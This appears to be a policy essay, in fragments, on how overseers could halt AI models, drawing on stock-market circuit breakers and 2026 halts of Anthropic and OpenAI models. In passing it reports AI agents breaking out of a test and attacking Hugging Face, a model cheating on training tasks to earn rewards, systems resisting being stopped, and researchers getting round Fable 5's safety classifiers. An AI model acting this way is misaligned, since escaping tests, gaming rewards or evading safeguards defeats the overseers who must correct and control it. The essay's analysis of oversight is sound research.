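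The strongest evidence concerns funding. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so independent pay may not explain the whole effect. It suggests developers could pay for outside testing without biasing the results, provided they don't choose the testers or control their fees.

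Court review is better at stopping a wrongful halt than at correcting a wrongful failure to halt, but it can be too slow to shorten a brief halt. Anthropic challenged its supply-chain designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A month later a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer analysis of November 2026. Those rulings came at least six months after the February designation, while the June order kept Anthropic's models offline for less than three weeks. At that speed, a court could have compensated Anthropic for the June order or restrained the next one, but it couldn't have ended the June order sooner.

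A developer can sue over a halt, but the people a halt would have protected usually can't sue if the overseer doesn't order one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. This gives an overseer that fears litigation a reason not to halt a model it has doubts about. A legislature can reduce this imbalance by requiring a halt in defined circumstances and letting people sue if the overseer doesn't comply, much as the US Congress let citizens sue the EPA for failing to perform a legal duty.

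## Whether fixed triggers can replace judgment, judged by stock-exchange circuit breakers

A law that requires a halt in defined circumstances still depends on an official to obey it or a citizen to sue. American stock exchanges automate the halt. A computer stops trading when share prices fall past a set threshold, and trading resumes after a set time.

An automatic halt should avoid some weaknesses of the other halts. Nobody has to decide to impose it, so nobody can lose their nerve, as the nuclear regulator's staff may have done over Davis-Besse, and a company has no official to lobby on the day. Schelling saw a similar advantage in threats that take effect without a further decision.

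Disuse may also matter less with fixed triggers. US exchanges halted the whole stock market in October 1997 and did not do so again for 22 years, until March 2020. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, all of the 9,000-plus shares and funds stopped trading on time that month. The market's data services test the system four times a year, so it can stay in working order without a real crisis.

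### The American rule

The circuit-breaker rule dates from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, fell 22.6%. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady argued that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

Under the current version, a computer receives the value of the S&P 500 every second and compares it with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day, and each can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time of day ends trading until the next day.

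People still have to choose those numbers, and they have found it difficult. The first rule, set in 1988, would halt trading if the Dow fell 250 points, which was then 12%. By October 1997, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 3.2%. The exchanges had raised the trigger to 350 points by then, but that was still a fall of only 4.5% when the Dow reached it on 27 October. Trading stopped for half an hour, and 24 minutes after it resumed, a second trigger closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, found little evidence that the market had needed a halt.

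The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for a cent, but the breaker didn't trip because the fall hadn't reached 10%. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the trigger to 7%.

People still exercise judgment when they set a fixed trigger, but they do it years before a halt instead of during a crisis. This protects the decision from panic but not from capture, because an industry can lobby for a lenient trigger when the rule is written.

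### Why traders might rush towards a trigger

A fixed trigger also has a weakness that a discretionary halt may avoid. Traders who see a halt coming may sell early so they aren't stuck with their shares, and their selling can push prices down to the trigger. Economists use the term "magnet effect" for this and any other behaviour near a known trigger that makes a halt more likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors normally adjust their holdings as news arrives, but during a halt shareholders must keep their shares whatever happens. This makes shares less attractive to hold going into a halt, so the price has to fall until somebody is willing to buy them. Investors foresee this and start selling once a halt looks possible.

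A simple example shows why the price also becomes more volatile. Suppose an index closed at 100 yesterday and trading stops if it falls to 93. Investors value shares at 2 points less if they will be locked into them by a halt. Let *V* be the level of the index if there were no circuit breaker, and *h* the chance of a halt. The price is then

*P* = *V* − 2*h*.

| Level without a breaker (*V*) | Chance of a halt (*h*) | Price (*P*) | Fall from the row above |
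|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 5% | 96.9 | |
| 96 | 15% | 95.7 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 40% | 94.2 | 1.5 |

The chances of a halt are invented, but they rise as the index nears the trigger, as they would in a real market. Each row adds one point of bad news. The price falls by more than one point each time because the news also makes a halt more likely, and the extra fall grows near the trigger.

Suppose more bad news then lowers *V* by another point, to 94. Without a breaker, the index would be down 6%, still above the trigger. If there is a breaker, the price falls to 93 once investors put the chance of a halt at 50%, so their expectation of a halt causes one.

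The size of the magnet effect depends on how much investors dislike being locked in. If they would give up only 0.1 points to avoid a fifteen-minute pause, the price at *V* = 94 could not fall below 93.9. The effect should therefore be weak for short halts and stronger for long ones.

Chen and his co-authors also looked for the effect in trades of S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows the index, between 2013 and 2020. According to Vereckey's summary, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, as the market neared a trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading picked up and sharp falls became more likely. The model predicts all of this, but the pattern only partly supports it because falling markets are usually volatile anyway.

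Chen and colleagues found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is irrational speculation and how much usefully shares risk. The model therefore doesn't imply that exchanges should abolish circuit breakers.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its CSI 300 share index fell 45% in three months the previous summer. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

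On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed after the pause and lasted about six minutes before the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index was down 5% by 9:42 a.m., and trading lasted about a minute after the pause. Regulators suspended the rule from the following day, which shows that officials can still remove a circuit breaker even though it halts trading without anyone's decision.

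In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index fell towards a trigger. Traders became more eager to buy and sell immediately, but standing offers didn't increase to match. The researchers found no such link in a comparison period without the breaker, when the index also moved far enough to have set it off.

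That comparison makes this some of the best evidence for a magnet effect, though it rests on two days of halts. The researchers also found no increase in the likelihood of further falls or in ordinary volatility. Weak manufacturing figures came out on 4 January, and the central bank set a lower official rate for the yuan on 7 January, although the researchers thought there had been no major economic news to explain the crashes.

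The design was probably at fault as well. Chinese share prices move more than American ones, and Hui Chen told Vereckey that a volatile market needs a wider threshold. The two triggers were also only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to fear the second. When American trading halted in 1997, the triggers were less than three points apart, and the market also hit the second one.

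### The four American halts of March 2020

American exchanges now halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. As Covid-19 spread, they halted trading at the first trigger four times in ten days, but the market never reached the second.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
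| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that prices kept falling after each halt, which suggests that they would have fallen more than 7% anyway, and that on 11 March the index fell 6.1% and then turned back before reaching the trigger.

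Those are reasonable points, but they don't show that traders behaved normally as prices fell. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second. Bad news had built up overnight, so there was very little trading before those halts to study. The 18 March halt is the only one that followed a gradual decline.

In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, Laura Kodres read the same events differently. She observed that the falls appeared to speed up towards the threshold and thought a magnet effect was at work, though she conceded that it was hard to say what would have happened without the halts. She would still keep circuit breakers, partly because a pause gives the systems that process trades time to catch up.

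In 2022 the World Federation of Exchanges published a study of the four halts. It found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that market conditions generally improved afterwards. The federation has an interest in that result because it represents the businesses that run circuit breakers. The study also compared shares at the bottom of the S&P 500 with shares just outside it and found no significant difference, but the halts stopped trading in both groups, so the comparison can't show what a halt does.

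*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in a group affected by a measure with changes in a group that wasn't. Shares became more volatile and costlier to trade immediately after the market reopened. But the halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest, and the study concluded that they helped to stabilise the market. It looked mainly at what followed the halts, so it provides little evidence on whether traders had rushed to sell beforehand.

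### Why the studies disagree

Market-wide halts are hard to study, mainly because they are rare. Before 2020 they had occurred on only one day in the United States. They also stop every share at once, so no similar shares are still trading on the same exchange for comparison. Researchers have to use other days or other countries, and a day when prices fall 7% is unlike almost any other. The S&P 500 has fallen that far during a day only 16 times since 1962.

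Most researchers have therefore studied limits on single shares or futures contracts. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found their results inconsistent. The rules differ between exchanges, and some only stop prices from moving further while trading continues. Many of the early studies used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the last few minutes before a limit.

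Laboratory markets avoid some of these problems because researchers can run the same market with and without a breaker. The Government Office for Science's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review by the economist Lucy Ackert, describes two experiments she ran with colleagues. In the first, published in 2001, some participants knew more than others about what an asset was worth. Trading sped up when a halt was close, but prices were no further from the asset's true value than in a market without halts. In the second, published in 2005, nobody had inside knowledge. Trading did not speed up, but temporary halts seemed to push prices further from the true value.

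Perhaps traders hurry only when they have information to use before trading halts. If so, a magnet effect would appear in only some crashes, and the conflicting studies could all be right about the markets they examined.

### South Korea's frequent halts

The American market-wide breaker appears not to have stopped trading since March 2020, but South Korea's now does so regularly. It halts trading for 20 minutes when an index falls by 8%. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the Korea Exchange used it on 6 November 2026 for the tenth time that year. The total appears to include halts on the exchange's smaller market, KOSDAQ.

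South Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which suspends computer-driven "program" trading for five minutes when futures prices move sharply. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 sidecars on the main market by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis.

On 28 July the exchange used a sidecar and then the full breaker, but the main index still closed 10.8% down (Prokerala, *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi*, 2026). It used both again in the same order the next day. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports critics' complaint that investors rush to place orders before a sidecar begins. A market official told Lee that frequent use had weakened the measure. The economist Shin Se-don replied that the market had been overheated and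 a correction was inevitable.

Shin has a point, since circuit breakers are meant to slow a fall and can't make investors want the shares. But the sidecar's thresholds date from 2001, and a move that was exceptional then had become common by 2026. The Dow's 250-point trigger went out of date in much the same way. An automatic power may survive long disuse, but if nobody updates its trigger, the trigger can go off so often that the power stops being an emergency measure.

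### Whether AI has anything to measure

Automatic halts are workable on stock exchanges partly because the S&P 500 is a widely accepted measure of the market and is updated every second. A false alarm stops trading for only 15 minutes, and restarting is easy because traders don't have to repair anything first. In the flash crash, prices recovered after an automatic five-second pause in the futures market.

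The nearest equivalent in AI is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are written descriptions of what a model could help someone do, so company staff have to judge from tests and expert opinion whether a model has reached one. A test score would be more precise, but it depends on which tasks the testers choose and how much time and help they give the model. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether the hypothetical Heron had reached the same threshold.

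Computing power is easier to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties but doesn't stop a release. The threshold would be a poor trigger for a halt because it measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. It would also become outdated, as the Dow's 250-point trigger did, because more developers can afford a run of that size as computing gets cheaper.

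An overseer could instead suspend a model after a set number of incidents, such as three serious ones in three months. But somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can count it, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The rule would also give developers a reason to investigate less. If two developers each had five serious incidents in that period, one that investigated thoroughly and found four would have to switch its model off, while one that barely looked and found two could carry on.

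A trigger also misses any danger that nobody thought to measure. Davis-Besse had instruments that would shut down the reactor automatically if the water pressure fell too low, but none that measured the thickness of the reactor's lid.

Automatic halts are more promising on a smaller scale. A developer already has continuous data about what its models do on its own servers. It could have software suspend a single account for an hour when a model appears to be attacking a hospital's network. A mistake would inconvenience one customer, and a person could check the case before the hour was up. This is closer to the short pauses that American exchanges use for individual shares than to a recall of the whole model.

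### Staying just below the line, or hurrying to beat it

Suppose a rule blocks any model that completes more than half of a set of hospital-hacking tests, and Heron completes 60%. If its developer trains Heron to be worse at hacking, so that it completes only 49%, the threat of a halt has made Heron safer. But the developer has no reason to go lower, even though a model at 49% is hardly less dangerous than one at 51%. And if the developer knows the tests, it may be able to reduce the score without reducing the ability.

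An overseer with discretion can leave a developer unsure how safe its model must be to avoid a halt. As in the earlier take-it-or-leave-it example, the developer may then make the model safer than the overseer requires. A published threshold removes that incentive, but it assures the developer that complying will prevent a halt.

A magnet effect is more likely when the trigger depends on events outside the developer's control. Suppose a law pauses all new releases for three months after the tenth serious AI incident in a year, and nine have already happened. Heron's developer wants six more weeks of testing, which it expects to save $60 million in later repairs and lawsuits. A three-month pause would cost it $150 million. If it sees a 60% chance of a tenth incident during those six weeks, the expected cost of waiting is

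0.6 × $150 million = $90 million.

The developer therefore skips the tests and releases Heron at once. With few incidents that year, the chance would be only 5% and the expected cost $7.5 million, so the developer would finish testing. Releasing an undertested model also makes the tenth incident more likely, as early selling brings a market closer to its trigger.

There's no direct evidence that AI developers would rush to release models before a pause, and they can't move as fast as traders because a company with a half-trained model has nothing to release. But a three-month pause would hurt a developer far more than a fifteen-minute halt hurts a trader, so a developer whose model was nearly ready would have a strong reason to hurry. A law could reduce the rush by exempting models that had already passed an outside review, or by applying the pause to recent releases too, so that launching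 early would gain the developer nothing.

### What would still need a decision

Chen advises regulators not to rely on price alone. He told Vereckey that they should look for more direct evidence that a market has stopped working, which takes judgment to gather and weigh. He saw no obvious signs of such a failure in March 2020. American exchanges and regulators don't depend entirely on the automatic rule, because they also keep broad powers to suspend trading in an emergency (Westlaw Journal, 2020). On paper, OpenAI also combines fixed thresholds with judgment, since its safety committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

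AI differs most from a stock market in how it can be restarted after a halt. An exchange can reopen after a fixed time because the pause itself is the remedy. A fifteen-minute pause won't remove Heron's ability to hack hospitals, so a timed restart would put the same dangerous model back in use. Somebody has to decide whether the developer has fixed the fault before the model restarts.

An automatic trigger could still help a timid overseer by changing what happens if it does nothing, as the shutdown at Davis-Besse did. If Heron went offline automatically, the overseer would not have to order the halt and would only need the patience to wait for a proper repair. The developer's lawyers and lobbyists would then concentrate on getting Heron restarted, and hospitals that relied on it would also press for a restart.

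## What happened when AI systems were halted

The most prominent halt of an AI system so far had no trigger set in advance. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, US officials decided that foreigners' access to the models endangered national security. Their order led Anthropic to take both models offline for everyone. The models came back within three weeks, after Anthropic added a safeguard and made promises about how it would release later models.

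### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit security holes in software better than all but the most skilled human specialists. The company gave it only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Everyone else got Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

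Anthropic released both models on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Officials had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, so they had a chance to ask for a delay before anyone was using the model.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The next morning, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, but offered no details of the threat. Anthropic kept both models running.

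The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

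A binding order worked in less than five hours after hours of persuasion had failed. This is some of the best evidence from AI that a legal power to halt achieves something that advice can't. It is weaker evidence for a halt-only body, because Lutnick could also threaten penalties.

### An export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these legal grounds against every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

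The hardest claim to defend was that using a model amounts to exporting it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department's own export bureau had concluded in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

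The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign companies can copy a model's abilities this way, having access to it is a little like possessing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. The export rules let companies give foreigners in the United States the compiled version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

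Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so even a quick ruling could hardly have shortened the halt. A developer more willing to risk the penalties might have kept its models online while it went to court, so the next overseer that borrows a power from another field can't assume the developer will comply within hours.

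### What the June order changed

Lutnick's letter did not describe the security concern in detail, so Anthropic had to work out what to fix. It concluded that the concern came from Amazon's report. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The model found several security holes and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

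The company worked with the government and Amazon on the problem for the next two weeks. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful to its intended users when it returned.

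The repair probably kept little from attackers. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic writes that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

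Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and had chosen to show Moussouris the report. The government has not published an assessment to compare it with. An administration official told Axios only that other models did not reach Mythos's level of danger. But if Anthropic's tests are accurate, this particular technique gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic's promises may matter more than the classifier. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls on 30 June cited the company's agreement to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards,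 and it offered staff and computing power for joint research.

So the government used an order about two existing models to gain influence over future ones. In the earlier take-it-or-leave-it calculation, the overseer could only accept or refuse the developer's offer. Here the developer was losing business every day, so it had a reason to improve its offer. Still, Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and might have made some of these promises anyway. The promises were also voluntary, so the government may need another threat to enforce them.

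Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasoning behind it, arguing that no developer can prevent every narrow way around a safeguard. It wrote that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when officials first raised it.

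### Who paid for it

Customers lost Fable 5 for about 18 days. More than 100 security researchers objected publicly that the ban was hampering defensive work, and Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models they were building. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, and a list of organisations the government trusted, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed unavailable for another five days because the government was worried about who could use the models.

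When the halt came, Anthropic had a financial reason to settle quickly, beyond the business it was losing each day. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Bove thought that open hostility with the government, or the risk that officials would turn off its models again, could hinder the sale.

The halt was also unusually easy for the government to order. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. The disruption to users was closer to that of blocking a model shortly before release than to that of recalling the hypothetical Heron, which hospitals had used for a year. The halt is therefore weak evidence of whether officials would withdraw a model that hospitals couldn't easily replace.

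### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, the government got OpenAI to delay a release without ordering it to. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American developer before a launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and to the public on 9 July.

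During those 13 days, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the tests and meetings but no change to the model. If the model did not change, the government gained information and time, and the public got the same model OpenAI had wanted to release in June.

Both sides called the arrangement voluntary. A White House official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

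The June order probably made OpenAI more cooperative, but we can't tell how much. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose two models, and one person told Axios after the order that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. But OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and had expected some kind of staggered release, though not government approval of each customer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the government's influence in this case to voluntary testing agreements that began in August 2024.

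### ChatGPT in Italy

A privacy regulator was the first to halt a widely used chatbot. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data, gave people too little information and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT throughout the country. Like Anthropic three years later, it withdrew more than the order covered because it couldn't run the service and comply.

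The Italian authority was much clearer about how the halt could end. Within two weeks it published conditions for restarting, with deadlines. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training, and ask users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had rewritten its notices and added forms. The authority had not required it to retrain the model. If OpenAI couldn't correct false statements ChatGPT made about a person, it only had to offer to erase the data.

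The ban also affected people who relied on ChatGPT. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that hide a person's location, so the recovery may have come partly from people who regained access to ChatGPT and partly from people who learned to work without it.

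### Cruise's robotaxis

California's suspension of Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had much longer-lasting effects. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet in San Francisco, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

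On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials complained that Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that a poor internet connection had probably interfered with the video, and that the staff present had not mentioned the dragging.

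Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the United States, although the order applied only in California. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides for the public. General Motors blamed cost and competition, so the suspension wasn't the only cause, but it gave competitors more than a year's advantage.

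This order was easier to issue than a recall of Heron would be, for two reasons. San Francisco still had driverless taxis from Cruise's competitor Waymo, so few passengers were stranded. Cruise had also lost the regulator's trust. As at Davis-Besse and Peach Bottom, a company that had to show it was honest or well run stayed shut much longer than one that only had to repair something, such as Anthropic, which needed a new classifier and was back in 18 days.

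### When developers stop themselves

Developers have also halted their own work, mostly during training and internal testing, which outside overseers rarely see. Perez reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two such halts from earlier that year, which it had not made public at the time. In February it had undone part of a model's training after finding that the model was earning rewards by cheating on its tasks. In April it had frozen some of the simulated environments it used for training.

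OpenAI announced a partial pause the same month. It could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. According to Perez, development continued. The framework commits OpenAI to halting development at the critical threshold until it has specified strong enough safeguards, but OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra had reached it.

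In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers agree not to pass a defined level of capability until they had met stated conditions. Independent evaluators working inside each company would have the right to publish what they found. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the proposal the same day.

When a single company pauses, its competitors can carry on. A shared checkpoint would address that problem, but Perez points out that the evaluators' role would rest on voluntary contracts, not law. The proposal also concerns how fast developers build new models, and leaves open who may stop a model that is already causing harm.

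### Nothing stopped most harmful systems

All the halts described above made the news, so they are a poor guide to how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Perez has made the most systematic attempt to measure this, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He developed his method on 80 of them and studied the other 1,400.

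Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports and coded every incident separately. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled disagreements between the models himself or by rules he had set in advance.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
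|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court ordered it | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Agencies and courts together stopped 99 systems, or about 8%. A "kill switch" in the usual sense was the rarest way of stopping a system.

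The 80% figure shows that most harms in the public record were not stopped before they were complete, but it does not show that 80% of dangerous systems go unstopped. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping centre in 2016, and the incident counts as one with no stop even though the centre took its robots out of service within days. The database also consists mainly of things that went wrong, so if a company quietly switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, the case will probably never be recorded.

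### Missing authority and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 cases where nobody stopped the system, somebody could have. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez found that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. By that count, giving somebody the power to halt would have supplied what was missing in about 80% of those 632 cases.

The result depends heavily on one rule. Perez decided in advance to count harms from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as gaps in authority, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. But nobody can reliably screen out such content before it spreads, so these harms could equally count as gaps in technology. Both AI coders cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 were counted as gaps in technology instead, the share of gaps in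 authority would fall from 80% to 41%.

The pattern also reverses for the systems that worry AI safety researchers most. Among agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, the technology to stop the system was missing in 30 cases and the authority to do so in five. Among physical harms, the technology was missing in 51 cases and the authority in 13. Full legal power to halt would have helped little in most of those cases, because nobody had built a way to stop the system in time.

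These smaller numbers are less reliable. The two AI coders agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. They were less reliable still at judging how autonomous a system was. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed the coding of five. He settled disagreements over agentic and physical cases himself. Most of the agentic cases also involved vehicles and robots, and only six of the 30 gaps in technology concerned software agents.

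Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise taxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022. The catalogue Perez used predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own security team and software stopped that attack without an order from any overseer and without knowing where it had come from.

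### Forty sets of rules, seven with a binding stop

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI, and found a binding requirement to stop in only seven: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. His count is generous because the Californian law, for instance, only requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels, and the system keeps running for everyone else.

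Of the seven laws, only the EU's, Vietnam's and one of South Korea's cover stopping a system in operation. Vietnam's, the most complete, requires developers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and officials can also require a suspension. None of the seven fully specifies how the companies involved should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may restart. The published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or a release, but none covers halting a model that is already running.

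The survey leaves out agreements with single companies, such as the terms Delaware's attorney general attached to OpenAI's restructuring. It also can't show whether the seven binding rules work, because a detailed law may go unused and an improvised order, like the one in June, may succeed.

Perez's proposals go well beyond a power to halt. He would require every company that controls part of an agent's operation to maintain a working means of stopping it. Regulators could issue emergency orders to cloud providers and other companies whose computers agents run on. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and set conditions for restarting. Independent evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models. Because some stops will fail, hospitals and banks would have to be able to provide minimum service without AI.

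The last proposal would also make a halt easier to order. In the earlier calculation, a recall that did the overseer 3 units of harm forced it to tolerate a model with a safety level of 3. If hospitals could keep operating without Heron and the harm fell to 1, the overseer could insist on a safety level of 5. But nobody has tried this whole arrangement, and keeping staff and equipment ready for a shutdown that may never happen would be expensive.

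### Copies that a halt can't reach

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because only the company and its cloud partners had the weights. Every request went to computers they controlled, so users everywhere lost access when they stopped running the model.

A halt prevents a model's later actions, but it doesn't reverse a payment an agent has already sent or restore a file it has deleted. The program that carries out the agent's instructions often runs on a different company's server, and it may still finish tasks it has already received or switch to another model. Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and none of them stops everything on its own.

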